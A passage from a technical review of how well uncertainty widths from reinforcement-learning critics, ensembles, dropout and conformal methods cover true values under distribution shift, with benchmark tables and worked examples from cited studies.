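| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process, rescaled on held-out data | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
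| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over each weight. A Gaussian process is a kernel method whose widths grow with distance from the data. The last two rows are the best and worst of the 11 methods that always return an interval, so coverage under hard shift fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for all 11.

Under hard shift, dropout's intervals covered slightly more of the true values than the ensemble's, despite being narrower, because its predictions were more accurate. The ensemble's root-mean-square error averaged 36% of the target's range and dropout's 23%, while the ensemble's average interval reached only about 20% of the range either side of the prediction. Dropout's higher coverage isn't good evidence that it is the safer choice, since Lawal and colleagues found no consistent difference between methods under hard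 shift when they scored width and misses together (p = 0.63). However, that test had little power because it used only seven datasets.

The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Beyond the training range, the 11 methods' coverage averaged 0.46, with individual results from 0 to 1. On the two datasets where the relation between inputs and outputs changed, it averaged 0.81. These two changes may have been smaller, so the higher coverage doesn't show that a changed environment is a minor problem for critics. The median method's error grew 1.4-fold for the engines and twofold for the sensor, but 70-fold for the water resistance of yacht hulls. Across all pairs of method and dataset, coverage tended to fall more where error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

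The sensor data also show that such a change can be hard to notice. For each input variable, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range. Yet in a rerun with one random seed, the ensemble's coverage fell from at least 0.93 on held-out hours before the change to between 0.77 and 0.84 in each month from December to March.

Under soft shift, the ensemble's coverage was ten points lower in the worst subgroup than overall, although the averages look reassuring. On three datasets, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, and the worst band is furthest from the training data. A critic whose policy is gradually moving away from its training data would have the same problem, and average coverage could hide it for some time.

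### Right order, wrong scale

Under hard shift, the ensemble's widths still ranked its errors fairly well, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.65 between width and error across the datasets. The networks tended to disagree more where their errors were larger, but the widths were often too narrow, and coverage was only 0.60.

If the errors were Gaussian, raising coverage from 60% to 95% would require intervals 2.3 times as wide, or a β of about 4.6. But β = 1.96 already gave 96% coverage on the unshifted data, so tuning β on that data wouldn't have led to the larger value. Lawal and colleagues suggest that a few labels from the new conditions might be enough to correct the scale. They didn't test whether a correction fitted to the old data would also work.

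A fixed multiplier keeps its coverage only if widths grow as fast as errors. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, measure this with a growth ratio:

growth ratio = (width after the shift / width before) / (error after the shift / error before).

If the errors double and the widths grow by half, the ratio of width to error falls to 0.75 times its earlier value. An interval with 95% coverage before the shift then has about 86% afterwards, even if the widths still rank every error correctly.

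A test on drug molecules showed a larger gap between ranking and coverage. Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, predicted how strongly molecules bind to proteins, and tested on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training data. Intervals from dropout covered 16% of cases, the lowest of all the methods, against a target of 90%. To measure ranking, they removed the predictions with the largest widths first and compared the remaining error with the error under a perfect ordering. Lower scores are better on this measure, and dropout scored 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the best methods and 0.80 for a constant width. Some of dropout's misses may come from noise in the binding measurements, which its spread doesn't represent.

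Tuning on held-out training data didn't solve the problem either. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method by its Winkler score, which for a 95% interval is the width plus, when the true value falls outside, 40 times its distance from the interval. The rank correlation between improvement in this score on the held-out data and improvement on the test data was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned settings beat the defaults in only 49% of runs.

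That average combines large changes in both directions. For the rescaled Gaussian process, tuning changed the kernel, and hard-shift coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.54 on one dataset and rose from 0.25 to 0.72 on another. The kernel determines how the model extrapolates, and the old data can't be used to test this. The same is probably true of a critic's dropout rate or the scale of its randomized priors.

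### Declining to answer

The twelfth method, a form of weighted conformal prediction, can decline to give an interval. It sets the interval from errors on held-out cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble the new one. If too few held-out cases resemble the new one, the interval is infinite, which Lawal and colleagues count as an abstention. Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of test cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the test cases lay beyond the training range.

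The method's answers were mostly reliable. It answered 63% of the engine cases, and its intervals covered the true value in 97% of those. On concrete, it answered only about eight cases per run, and coverage was 67%. Because the method compares inputs, it can't detect a change in how they relate to the true value, and its high coverage on the engines was not guaranteed.

Better estimates of resemblance wouldn't have reduced the abstentions, because the method had too few relevant held-out cases. Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights for six datasets under soft shift, and with these the method abstained on 28% of cases instead of 26%.

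A cautious agent could treat an abstention as a reason to avoid an action. Abstentions are harder to handle when training the critic, because a bootstrapped target requires a value for the next state even when the method gives no bound for it.

The choice of held-out cases can also make intervals look better than they are, as it did with the engine data. Each engine contributes many similar rows. When Lawal and colleagues held out random rows instead of whole engines, the simplest conformal method's coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90, even without shift. The underlying model, a set of boosted trees, had already trained on other rows from the same engines, so its held-out errors were too small. Transitions from one episode also resemble each other, so a critic's held-out data should consist of whole episodes.

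### Tests without noise

Critics' widths usually have no noise term, and in ordinary regression this makes a large difference. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, the 2016 paper that made ensembles a standard method, reports negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises confident errors, on Boston house prices. Five networks whose only width was their disagreement scored 17.28. A single network with a learned variance scored better, at 2.55, although its predictions were no more accurate. But the comparison is harsh on disagreement, because houses with the same recorded features sell for different prices, and disagreement isn't meant to cover that variation.

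Deterministic simulators avoid this difficulty because the same input always gives the same output. All of the error comes from the network, so a width based only on disagreement can be tested fairly. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks on 85 simulated crashes to predict how a car's steel bumper beam deforms, given the thickness of its two parts, and tested them on another five. Coverage was the share of 101 time steps at which the true displacement of one point on the beam lay within two standard deviations of the prediction.

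| | Ensemble of ten | Monte Carlo dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean coverage (target 95%) | 42.2% | 100% |
| Coverage on each test crash | 5%, 6%, 65%, 67%, 67% | 100% on all five |
| Mean width of the band | 7.65 mm | 13.75 mm |
| Mean prediction error | 2.89% | 4.50% |

The ensemble predicted better, but its bands were far too narrow. Nine of its ten networks had learned almost the same function, with the same bias, so the common error described in the previous section also occurs in a real simulation. The tenth network had trained badly, and on three of the crashes its poor predictions widened the band and raised coverage to about two thirds. On the other two crashes, coverage was 5% and 6%. A larger multiplier would help only partly, because scaling the ensemble's bands up to dropout's average width would still leave the narrowest one 4.4 mm wide, compared with 14.5 mm for dropout's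 band on the same crash.

Chavare describes the dropout bands as well calibrated, but 100% coverage against a target of 95% suggests that they were too wide. The network learned its own dropout rates, which started at 0.10 and ended between 0.08 and 0.14, so the starting value may have largely set the scale of the bands. Dropout's coverage was 16% on the drug molecules and 100% here, which is roughly what one would expect if the scale of the width doesn't depend directly on the error. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from five crashes and one point on the beam, and neighbouring time steps are far from independent.

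Judging by the thicknesses listed in Chavare's paper, three of the five test beams lie slightly outside the stated design range, and the ensemble disagreed most on those three. With only five beams, this could easily be a coincidence, and Chavare did not design the study to test distribution shift.

Tangsali and colleagues got a better result with disagreement alone, after rescaling the widths. They trained models on airflow around cars with one rear-end shape. Their ensemble, dropout and Gaussian process all generally gave larger widths where errors were larger, and rescaling the widths on held-out cars brought coverage close to the nominal level on other cars of the same shape. *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression* (2021) also compared intervals with a known true function. Its ensemble trained on resampled data had coverage well below 0.95 only outside the training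 range.

### When ensemble members disagree

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a major source of the view that ensembles give the most reliable uncertainty estimates under shift. It compared common methods on classifying images, text and advertising clicks. Ensembles did best on most measures, but every method's estimates got worse as the shift increased.

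A later study, *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (Doyle, 2025), suggests that ensembles may be informative only under a large shift. Doyle studied networks that predict a person's outcome with and without a treatment. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the treatment, similar to a critic's comparison of two actions. Doyle used artificial data, where the true effect is known, to measure the Spearman correlation between the width and the error of the estimate.

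| Artificial dataset | Ensemble of five | Monte Carlo dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong shift | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Moderate shift | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mild shift | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Doyle's explanation is that the five networks learned different functions where data were sparse, but nearly the same function when the shift was weaker. Their remaining disagreement was then almost unrelated to their error. With dropout, disagreement was still somewhat related to error, because dropout perturbs a network even if retraining would produce the same one.

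This explanation fits the crash study, but the experiment doesn't isolate the strength of the shift, because the three datasets also use different formulas for the outcomes. Elsewhere, the paper describes the shift in the second dataset as strong. If that is right, the ensemble failed under one strong shift and succeeded under another.

Some evidence from chemistry suggests that a moderate shift can be harder to detect than an extreme one. *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles* (2024) tested whether an ensemble could flag molecular structures on which its error would be more than three times the usual average. The ensemble classified 96% of ordinary test structures correctly. On structures that the paper calls inconsistent, it classified 72% correctly and missed large errors on 26%. On molecules that had been pulled apart, a more extreme change, it classified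 80% correctly and missed large errors on 11%.

Doyle also tested dropout on real data about twins. After deliberately biased sampling, the correlation between width and error was 0.90. But the dropout variances detected unfamiliar cases only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.62. A critic's widths may therefore rank its errors well without being much use for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

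### What bootstrapped targets change

In all of these experiments, the models trained on correct or at least unbiased labels, which is why coverage could be 0.96 on familiar cases and low only on unfamiliar ones. A critic instead trains on bootstrapped targets, which spread its errors from regions with sparse data to familiar state-action pairs.

Bootstrapped targets also pass disagreement between critics back to earlier states, unless all the critics share one target. Regression tests cannot distinguish shared targets from separate ones, because every network is trained on the same fixed labels. One also cannot tell from regression results whether bootstrapping would raise or lower coverage overall.

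The test cases in these experiments were also fixed in advance, whereas a policy tends to pick actions whose values the critic overestimates. An ensemble that covers 60% of a shifted test set could therefore cover far fewer of the actions the policy picks.

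## Critic widths compared with measured values

Researchers usually have to measure the correct values for a critic themselves, whereas a regression benchmark comes with the correct answers. They freeze a policy, train a critic for it, and average the policy's returns over many simulator runs from chosen states. They can then compare the critic's error with its width, both in states the policy often visits and in states it rarely reaches.

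### Measuring the true value

Diaz-Bone and colleagues used this design in September 2026 for the cart-pole test described earlier, while developing an exploration algorithm called DEVOTE. They froze the policy and trained only the critics for two million steps. They then chose six configurations of the cart and pole, from balanced upright to pinned against the end of the rail, and combined each with 20 angular velocities of the pole, for 120 test states in total.

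The reference value for each state is the average of 16 runs of up to 2,500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards have practically no weight. The density of the policy's visits was estimated from 30,000 states. The third of the test states with the highest density counted as familiar, and the third with the lowest density counted as unfamiliar. The same was done for the cheetah, a simulated running robot.

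Measured coverage can be low because each reference value averages too few runs, even if the widths are correct. Suppose a critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and its 95% intervals are exactly right, while individual returns vary with a standard deviation of 4. The average of 16 returns then has a standard error of 1, and measured coverage would be only 83%. It would be 93% with 100 runs per state and 37% with a single run.

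The reference value must also include the same rewards as the critic's prediction. Soft Actor-Critic normally adds a bonus for varied actions to the critic's targets, so its predictions include future bonuses that a plain average of returns omits. Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed this bonus from their targets. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, a study of critics for controlling buses, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) calculate how large the mismatch can get. A constant bonus at every later step accumulates just as a penalty in the target does. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step could make the critic's prediction differ from the task's return by 99, even if the critic predicts its own objective perfectly.

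### A randomized prior in the training target

The cart-pole critics use randomized priors, so the prediction of member z is the sum f(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z) of a trained and a fixed random network. Putting this sum into the temporal-difference error and collecting the fixed terms gives

r̃ + γ·f(s′, a′, z) − f(s, a, z), with r̃ = r + γ·g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z).

So f learns from an altered reward r̃, which includes the change in the prior from one state to the next. If the reward is 1 and the prior is −2 in the current state and 3 in the next, r̃ is 5.97. For a member with the opposite prior, it is −3.97. If f could fit r̃ exactly, it could settle at the true value minus g, and the priors would cancel. A real network fits r̃ imperfectly, and bootstrapping spreads the errors to other states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe this as the prior leaking into the reward signal.

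Their remedy splits the critic into parts with separate losses:

- **A base network b(s, a)** learns the value from the real reward, by ordinary temporal differences. It doesn't depend on z.
- **A corrector c(s, a, z)** learns to equal −g on the visited state-action pairs, so that c + g is close to zero there and usually not elsewhere.
- **A residual network** learns the discounted sum of whatever c + g will be left over at later steps.

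The prediction is the sum of all three plus g, and the width is the prediction's standard deviation over z. Like universal value-function uncertainties, the width therefore reflects unfamiliar states further along the policy's path.

On the cart-pole task, separated training improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between width and error across the priors tested. Ordinary training gave nearly the same width everywhere and slightly overestimated the values. On the cheetah task, separated training did better on both measures only with fairly smooth priors, and ordinary training badly overestimated the values when the prior varied quickly. That fits the explanation, since a fast-changing g makes r̃ noisier. These results come from three training runs per setting, and neighbouring test states along a sweep are far from independent.

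Neither version predicted values well in some of the rarely visited regions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that the bands in their plots show one standard deviation and are not calibrated intervals, so the reference value may fall outside them. They don't report coverage, although they could have computed it from the prediction, width and reference value they had for each test state.

More fundamentally, the correlations are not evidence of coverage. The real reward appears only in the loss of the base network b, which all members share, so they also share any error in b, and the width contains no direct information about it. The widths and errors correlate because both tend to be large where data are scarce. This correlation is useful for ranking, but it doesn't determine which multiplier to use.

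The test is also easier than a critic's normal use. The policy is frozen, so it can't shift toward actions that the critic overrates. In the cart-pole states, the first action is always zero, so the test provides little evidence about unusual actions in familiar states, which are the main problem in offline learning.

The full DEVOTE agent also uses a different quantity from the one in this test. The agent sums the absolute value of c + g along the path, while the test takes the standard deviation of a signed sum. If c + g is +2 at one step and −2 at the next, the signed sum for that member is close to zero, but the absolute sum is almost 4. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the absolute version worked better for exploration, but they measured the correlations for the signed version.

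### Spread that collapses between clusters

Even without bootstrapping, the spread can be very small where predictions are wrong. In a regression test with one input, Diaz-Bone and colleagues put all the training data into three tight clusters of 50 points. An ensemble of ten networks gave wrong predictions with little spread in the gaps between the clusters. The same happened with a set of predictors that used ordinary random networks as priors.

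The priors failed because a typical small random network is close to a straight line over the range tested. When training cancels a straight line at two clusters, it also cancels the line everywhere between them, and this holds for every member. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced these priors with sums of random cosine waves, which approximate a Gaussian process. A length scale ℓ controls how far apart two inputs must be for the prior's values at those inputs to be unrelated.

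This preserves uncertainty in the gaps between data clusters, but it also makes the width depend on the choice of ℓ. For example, if the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the function at clusters at 2 and 8, an exact Gaussian process has a remaining standard deviation at 5 of about 1.0 with ℓ = 1 and 0.25 with ℓ = 5. This fourfold difference in width does not depend on the prediction error. For their exploration experiments, Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose ℓ by how well the agent explored, and the best values were 1 in a point maze and 7.5 for the cheetah.

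They also compared the priors on eight standard regression datasets, after removing the middle third of the data along one input. The detection score is the AUROC for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones with unusually large errors, and the other score is the Pearson correlation between width and error.

| Source of the width | Detection, eight datasets | Correlation, eight datasets | Detection, artificial data | Correlation, artificial data |
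| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary random-network prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Cosine prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Cosine prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |

On the real datasets, the best detector of unfamiliar inputs had the widths least correlated with error, while the plain ensemble, the worst detector, had the most correlated. The contrast was greatest on the power-plant data, where the cosine prior with ℓ = 0.25 recognised unfamiliar inputs with a detection score of 0.907, but its widths were almost unrelated to the errors, with a correlation of 0.015. The correlations on real data are approximate because the true function is unknown and a network trained on the full dataset was used in its place.

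### Signed errors under cautious targets

The absolute error hides whether a critic is too high or too low, which decides whether an upper or a lower bound fails. Zhang and colleagues measured the signed error. (Yifan Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang of the electricity-network controller.) Their agent decides how long buses should wait at each of 22 stops on a simulated line. They trained ten critics towards one shared target, which used either the minimum or the mean of the ten predictions at the next state, and kept everything else the same. In three training runs of each version, the average error in units of the task's return was:

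- −673 with the minimum
- +16 with the mean

The error was smaller with the mean in every run, and the agents also earned more reward.

The gap between the mean and the minimum accumulates through bootstrapping, up to 99-fold at Zhang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99. An average gap of about 7 could therefore explain the whole difference of 690. However, the two versions also learn different policies and collect different data, and Zhang and colleagues note that the algebra alone doesn't prove the mechanism.

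In the idealised case, all ten critics share the target, so they also share the accumulated deduction, and their disagreement doesn't reflect it. For ten independent Gaussian predictions with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the mean and the minimum is 1.54σ, and the accumulated error is about 152σ. An interval of two standard deviations around the mean prediction would therefore lie far below the true value almost everywhere, even in states with plenty of data. The lower bound would hold only because it is far too low, and the upper bound would fail. A designer who trains critics on minimum targets and then uses their spread as an exploration bonus shouldn't expect the resulting upper bound to exceed the true value.

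An average error of +16 doesn't show that the critics with the mean target were accurate, because errors of +500 and −468 would also average +16. Zhang and colleagues call the change an improvement in calibration, which is fair for the average, but they don't compare individual errors with the critics' spread.

Zhang and colleagues do plot errors against how unusual a state is, measured by its distance from the centre of the visited states. On the bus line, the errors of two standard methods rose steeply in unusual states, while those of their ensemble stayed lowest throughout. The ensemble's average error was 1,647, against 4,343 and 5,945 for the other two. The comparison favours the ensemble in two ways. First, they rescale each method's predictions to the mean and standard deviation of the observed returns, which removes the errors of scale and bias that a width would have to cover. Second,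 for every state, they keep only the ensemble member closest to the observed return. With the five critics from the first section, at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 and a true value of 7, this rule would report an error of 2 instead of 3, and adding members could lower that error but never raise it. They acknowledge that the result doesn't measure calibration. They also use a single return per decision as the reference, so even a perfect critic would appear to make errors.

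The same measure on four simulated robots shows that a less accurate version of a method can earn a higher return. On the cheetah, an early version of their method had an error of 30 and a return of 10,618, while the main version had an error of 82 and an average return of 19,661. The errors and the first return each come from a single training run, so this example does not establish a trend.

### Telling familiar states from unfamiliar ones

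Several years before these studies, researchers began testing whether critics' widths can flag unfamiliar states. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half. They then swapped the halves, so the agents started on the right and had to go left. Some critics had ten bootstrapped output heads, with or without randomized priors. Others used Monte Carlo dropout, with either a fixed rate or rates learned by Concrete Dropout.

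The bootstrapped heads disagreed more in the swapped grid than in the original throughout training, and their disagreement in the original grid fell as the agent gained experience. Randomized priors widened the gap between the grids. With dropout, the width in the original grid sometimes rose during training, and at some stages it was larger there than in the swapped grid. A threshold on the dropout width would have worked for some snapshots of the agent and failed for others, and learning the dropout rate didn't fix this. Dropout's behavior is expected from the analyses by Osband and by Verdoja and Kyrki, in which the width needn't shrink with more data.

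In the follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) turned the width into a yes-or-no test. A state counts as unfamiliar if its width exceeds the mean width on the training data by more than one standard deviation. They changed the grid in gradual steps, and moved the landing pad in a lunar-lander game in the same way. They measured the test by its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unfamiliar states caught. The bootstrapped heads scored from 0.67 to 0.96 on the grid, rising with the size of the change, and up to 0.90 on the lander. Dropout scored from 0.02 to 0.74 on the grid and from 0.28 to 0.48 on the lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change.

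If half of the tested states are unfamiliar, a baseline test that flags every state as unfamiliar scores 0.67. The bootstrapped heads did no better than this baseline on the smallest change, and dropout on the lander did worse. A slight shift may therefore go undetected, much as it did with the ensembles in the regression studies of the previous section.

Ensembles outperform dropout more clearly in this comparison than in the regression tests. In the engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, dropout had slightly better coverage than ensembles under hard shift. One possible reason for the difference is that a critic's targets change throughout training and its predictions grow larger, and dropout's width depends directly on prediction size. But the grid and the lander are small, deterministic tasks, and Sedlmeier and colleagues tested detection, not whether the widths matched the errors.

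### Errors of learned dynamics models

Some offline methods get their width from an ensemble that predicts the next state instead of the value. The agent then trains inside the learned model, with a penalty on the reward wherever the width is large. The true error is much easier to measure for next-state predictions than for values, because one step in the simulator gives the actual next state.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this to test widths on the very states that a policy seeks out because the model is wrong about them. For the easier of their two tests, they trained the model on data from one policy and tested it on data from others. For the harder test:

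1. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty.
2. They compared the return that the model predicted for each policy with its real return, and kept the five policies that the model overrated most.
3. They recorded the states and actions of these policies inside the model, together with the widths.
4. They loaded each recorded state and action into the real simulator and measured how far the model's next state was from the true one.

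The table gives Spearman correlations between width and squared error, averaged over datasets and twelve runs.

| Width | Cheetah, other policies' data | Cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploited model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
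| Largest noise predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Exploitation weakened the better widths considerably on the cheetah but hardly at all on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. So selecting for the model's mistakes can damage a width's ranking, but doesn't always. The two widths in the bottom rows, both from published algorithms, were nearly useless on the cheetah. This suggests that a width should be tested before it is used in an algorithm, even if it comes from an ensemble.

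Lu and colleagues also found that the widths followed the model's error more closely than distance from the training data. Some states far from that data had small widths. This is a flaw for detecting unfamiliar states, but a small width is correct if the model predicts those states well. By contrast, the cosine priors on the power-plant data detected unfamiliar inputs but did not rank the errors.

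These correlations are stronger than most of those for critics, but the problem is simpler because the model learns from fixed, correct labels and the error is for one step. A value error adds up the consequences of many such steps, and the agent may reach states it wouldn't have reached without the earlier mistakes. The theory behind the penalty requires it to be at least as large as the damage from each step's error, and a rank correlation can't establish that.

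### Counting coverage for a policy's value

Neither of the 2026 studies of deep critics above reports how often an interval contained the true value. Researchers in off-policy evaluation study coverage for a single number, the average return of a fixed policy over its starting states, estimated from data that other policies collected. Coverage there instead means the share of repeated datasets for which the interval would contain that fixed number.

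Fitted Q-evaluation is the most direct way to get the estimate. It trains a critic for the fixed policy by repeated regression on bootstrapped targets, then averages its predictions over the starting states. For the interval, the usual approach is the statistical bootstrap, which despite the name has nothing to do with bootstrapped targets. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022), which develops the theory for a class of models that includes neural networks, sets out the procedure:

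1. Run fitted Q-evaluation on the whole dataset to get the estimate v.
2. Give the data random weights, as if drawing a new dataset from the old one with replacement, and run it again to get v₁. Repeat this B times.
3. Compute the differences v₁ − v, v₂ − v and so on.
4. Find the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of the differences lie. Call them q_low and q_high.
5. Return the interval from v − q_high to v − q_low.

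If v is 50, q_low is −2 and q_high is 6, the interval runs from 44 to 52. It extends further below v than above it because resampled estimates tend to exceed the original estimate, which probably exceeds the true value in the same way. An ordinary critic ensemble's interval, the mean plus or minus a width, doesn't correct for this. It also needs a multiplier to set its scale, whereas here the quantiles set it.

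The procedure still can't detect an error that all the estimates share, because it cancels when they are compared. Missing data can go undetected in a similar way. If only one of 100 episodes contains a crucial action, about 37% of the resampled datasets will lack it, and the estimates will vary accordingly. If no episode contains it, all the resampled datasets will lack it too, and the interval may be narrow and wrong. Kostrikov and Nachum state in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) that the intervals are correct if there are enough data and the data cover what the policy does. These conditions often fail in practice.

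*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) proves that its method's estimate of the error distribution becomes exact as the data grow. On Cliff Walking, a small grid task, the intervals were too narrow with only 10 episodes, but their coverage approached the nominal level as the number of episodes increased. Some of that shortfall is ordinary small-sample error. Even for the mean of ten Gaussian samples, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval covers the true value only about 90% of the time. With more data, the method's intervals were much tighter than those of an older approach based on importance sampling.

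Importance sampling reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it than the policy that recorded it. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the episode gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. Confidence intervals that account for this must be very wide.

Measuring coverage takes a lot of computation, which may be one reason so few people do it for large networks. If the true coverage is 95%, an estimate from 200 datasets has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If each interval needs 100 resamples, that estimate requires training about 20,000 critics. Hao and colleagues cut the running time about tenfold by resampling smaller datasets.

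*CoinDICE* (2020) uses generalised empirical likelihood instead of resampling. Roughly, it reweights the observed transitions, within a statistical limit, to find the lowest and highest values it can give the policy, and these are the ends of the interval. Suppose the coin-flip action gave 0 in 50 of 100 tries and 14 in the other 50. At the 95% level, the total weight of the 14s may vary between 0.40 and 0.60, so the interval runs from 5.6 to 8.4. But if an agent has tried the action twice and received 14 both times, reweighting cannot lower the average, and the interval shrinks to the single value 14, which is wrong. The paper's coverage result is therefore for large datasets, although the paper also proves a bound for finite ones. It reports better results than several strong alternatives on a range of benchmarks.

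### Intervals that account for shift

In *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) object that these approaches need large samples, while a health study may have only a few hundred observations. They also object that the approaches neglect the difference between the states the policy visits and those in the data. Their own intervals have a finite-sample guarantee and allow dependent observations from a mixture of unknown policies.

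The method gives each state-action pair a weight τ. Ideally this is the share of the policy's visits that go to the pair, divided by the pair's share of the data, so a pair with 2% of the visits and 0.5% of the data would have a weight of 4. Write R(τ) for the value estimate from the weighted rewards. The basic interval runs from

the largest R(τ) − M(τ) − σ to the smallest R(τ) + M(τ) + σ,

over all the weights that the model can represent. M(τ) limits the bias from using imperfect weights, and σ allows for sampling error. The interval is valid for every choice of τ at once, so if the optimiser finds poor weights, the result is an interval that is wider than necessary, not one that misses.

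This is an attractive property, and critic ensembles have nothing like it.

There is a catch in the basic version. A larger network can represent better weights, which reduces M, but the allowance σ has to grow with the number of possible weights. Zhou and colleagues remove this trade-off for the lower end of the interval by adding a penalty G(τ), which is zero at τ = 1 and increases as the policy moves away from the data. The sampling term is then

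σ = [ C·V + λ·G(C) ] / (1 − γ) × √( 2 ln(4/δ) / n ),

where V is the largest possible value, C is the largest weight that the penalty allows, λ is the strength of the penalty, δ is the failure probability and n is the number of transitions. The size of the network doesn't appear.

The guarantee is still loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, V is 100. If δ is 5%, a million transitions with no reweighting (C = 1) give a σ of about 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Reducing σ to 1 would take almost 900 million transitions. In an illustration on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, Zhou and colleagues obtained an interval of length 7.14, shorter than the intervals that suffer from the trade-off.

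In the paper's title, "shift" means a difference between policies. The proofs assume that the environment still responds as it did during data collection, so they do not cover a robot carrying a heavier load.

### Why a policy's value is easier to cover

A policy's value is an average over many states, so errors that differ between states partly cancel. If a critic's errors at 100 equally likely starting states are independent with a standard deviation of 5, a 95% interval for the value of one state must be ±9.8, but an interval for the average value over all 100 only needs to be ±0.98. If the critic were instead 5 too high at half of the states and 5 too low at the rest, an interval of ±1 would contain the policy's value but miss the value of every individual state.

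The average also leaves out most actions. An action the policy never takes does not affect the policy's value, so a critic can be very wrong about it without making the interval wrong. But an agent trying to improve has to compare these actions with its current choice, and a cautious agent would need the lower bound to hold for each of them.

In off-policy evaluation, someone fixes the policy before looking at the data. If a hospital instead evaluates 20 candidate policies on one dataset and adopts the one with the highest estimate, the earlier selection problem applies, and coverage for the adopted policy could fall from 95% to about 60%, as it did with 20 equally good actions. The drop would probably be smaller in practice, because estimates from one dataset usually share some of their errors.

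## What returns in reinforcement learning reveal about widths

Measuring coverage can take thousands of training runs, so most researchers who propose a critic width use a test that needs less computation. They train one agent with the width and another without it, or with a different form of it, and compare the returns.

### What the comparison can show

Suppose a critic estimates the value of action A at 12 with a width of 0.5, and action B at 14 with a width of 3. Their true values are 10 and 7. An agent that ignores the widths takes B. A cautious agent compares the lower bounds, which are 11.5 and 11 with β = 1, so it takes A and earns 3 more. But A's interval runs from 11.5 to 12.5 and B's from 11 to 17, so neither contains the true value. Comparing the two agents' returns would correctly show that the widths are useful, even though their coverage is zero.

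Widths can also be reliable without improving returns. If the critic estimated the two actions' values correctly, at 10 and 7, and gave each a width of 1, each interval would contain the true value. But subtracting the widths wouldn't change the agent's choice, so the returns would be the same with and without them.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) provides a fairly clean on-off comparison in offline learning with a learned model of the environment. It modifies MBPO, an algorithm that trains a policy partly on transitions generated by the model. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r with r − λu, where u estimates the model's error. If u is at least as large as that error at every state-action pair, and λ is large enough, the policy's return under the penalised reward is a lower bound on its real return. For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory's most general value of λ is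 99.

In practice, u is the largest noise level that any model in an ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They leave λ for the user to choose, and say it should be larger if u underestimates the true error and smaller if u greatly overestimates it. Tuning λ can therefore make up for a width on the wrong scale.

MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets and averaged 36.7 to MBPO's 23.5, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The exception was a mixture of medium and expert data for the hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. MOPO's penalty mattered most when a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle that wasn't in its data. MOPO's return on that task was 2,531, and MBPO's was 14.

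This is good evidence that the penalty helps. It fits the later finding by Lu and colleagues that this kind of width ranks the model's errors fairly well, but neither result shows whether u was large enough to satisfy the theorem. With a simulator, one can also penalise an agent by the model's true error and measure how much return is lost by using the heuristic width instead. But even equal returns wouldn't establish coverage, because λ could still be correcting the scale of u.

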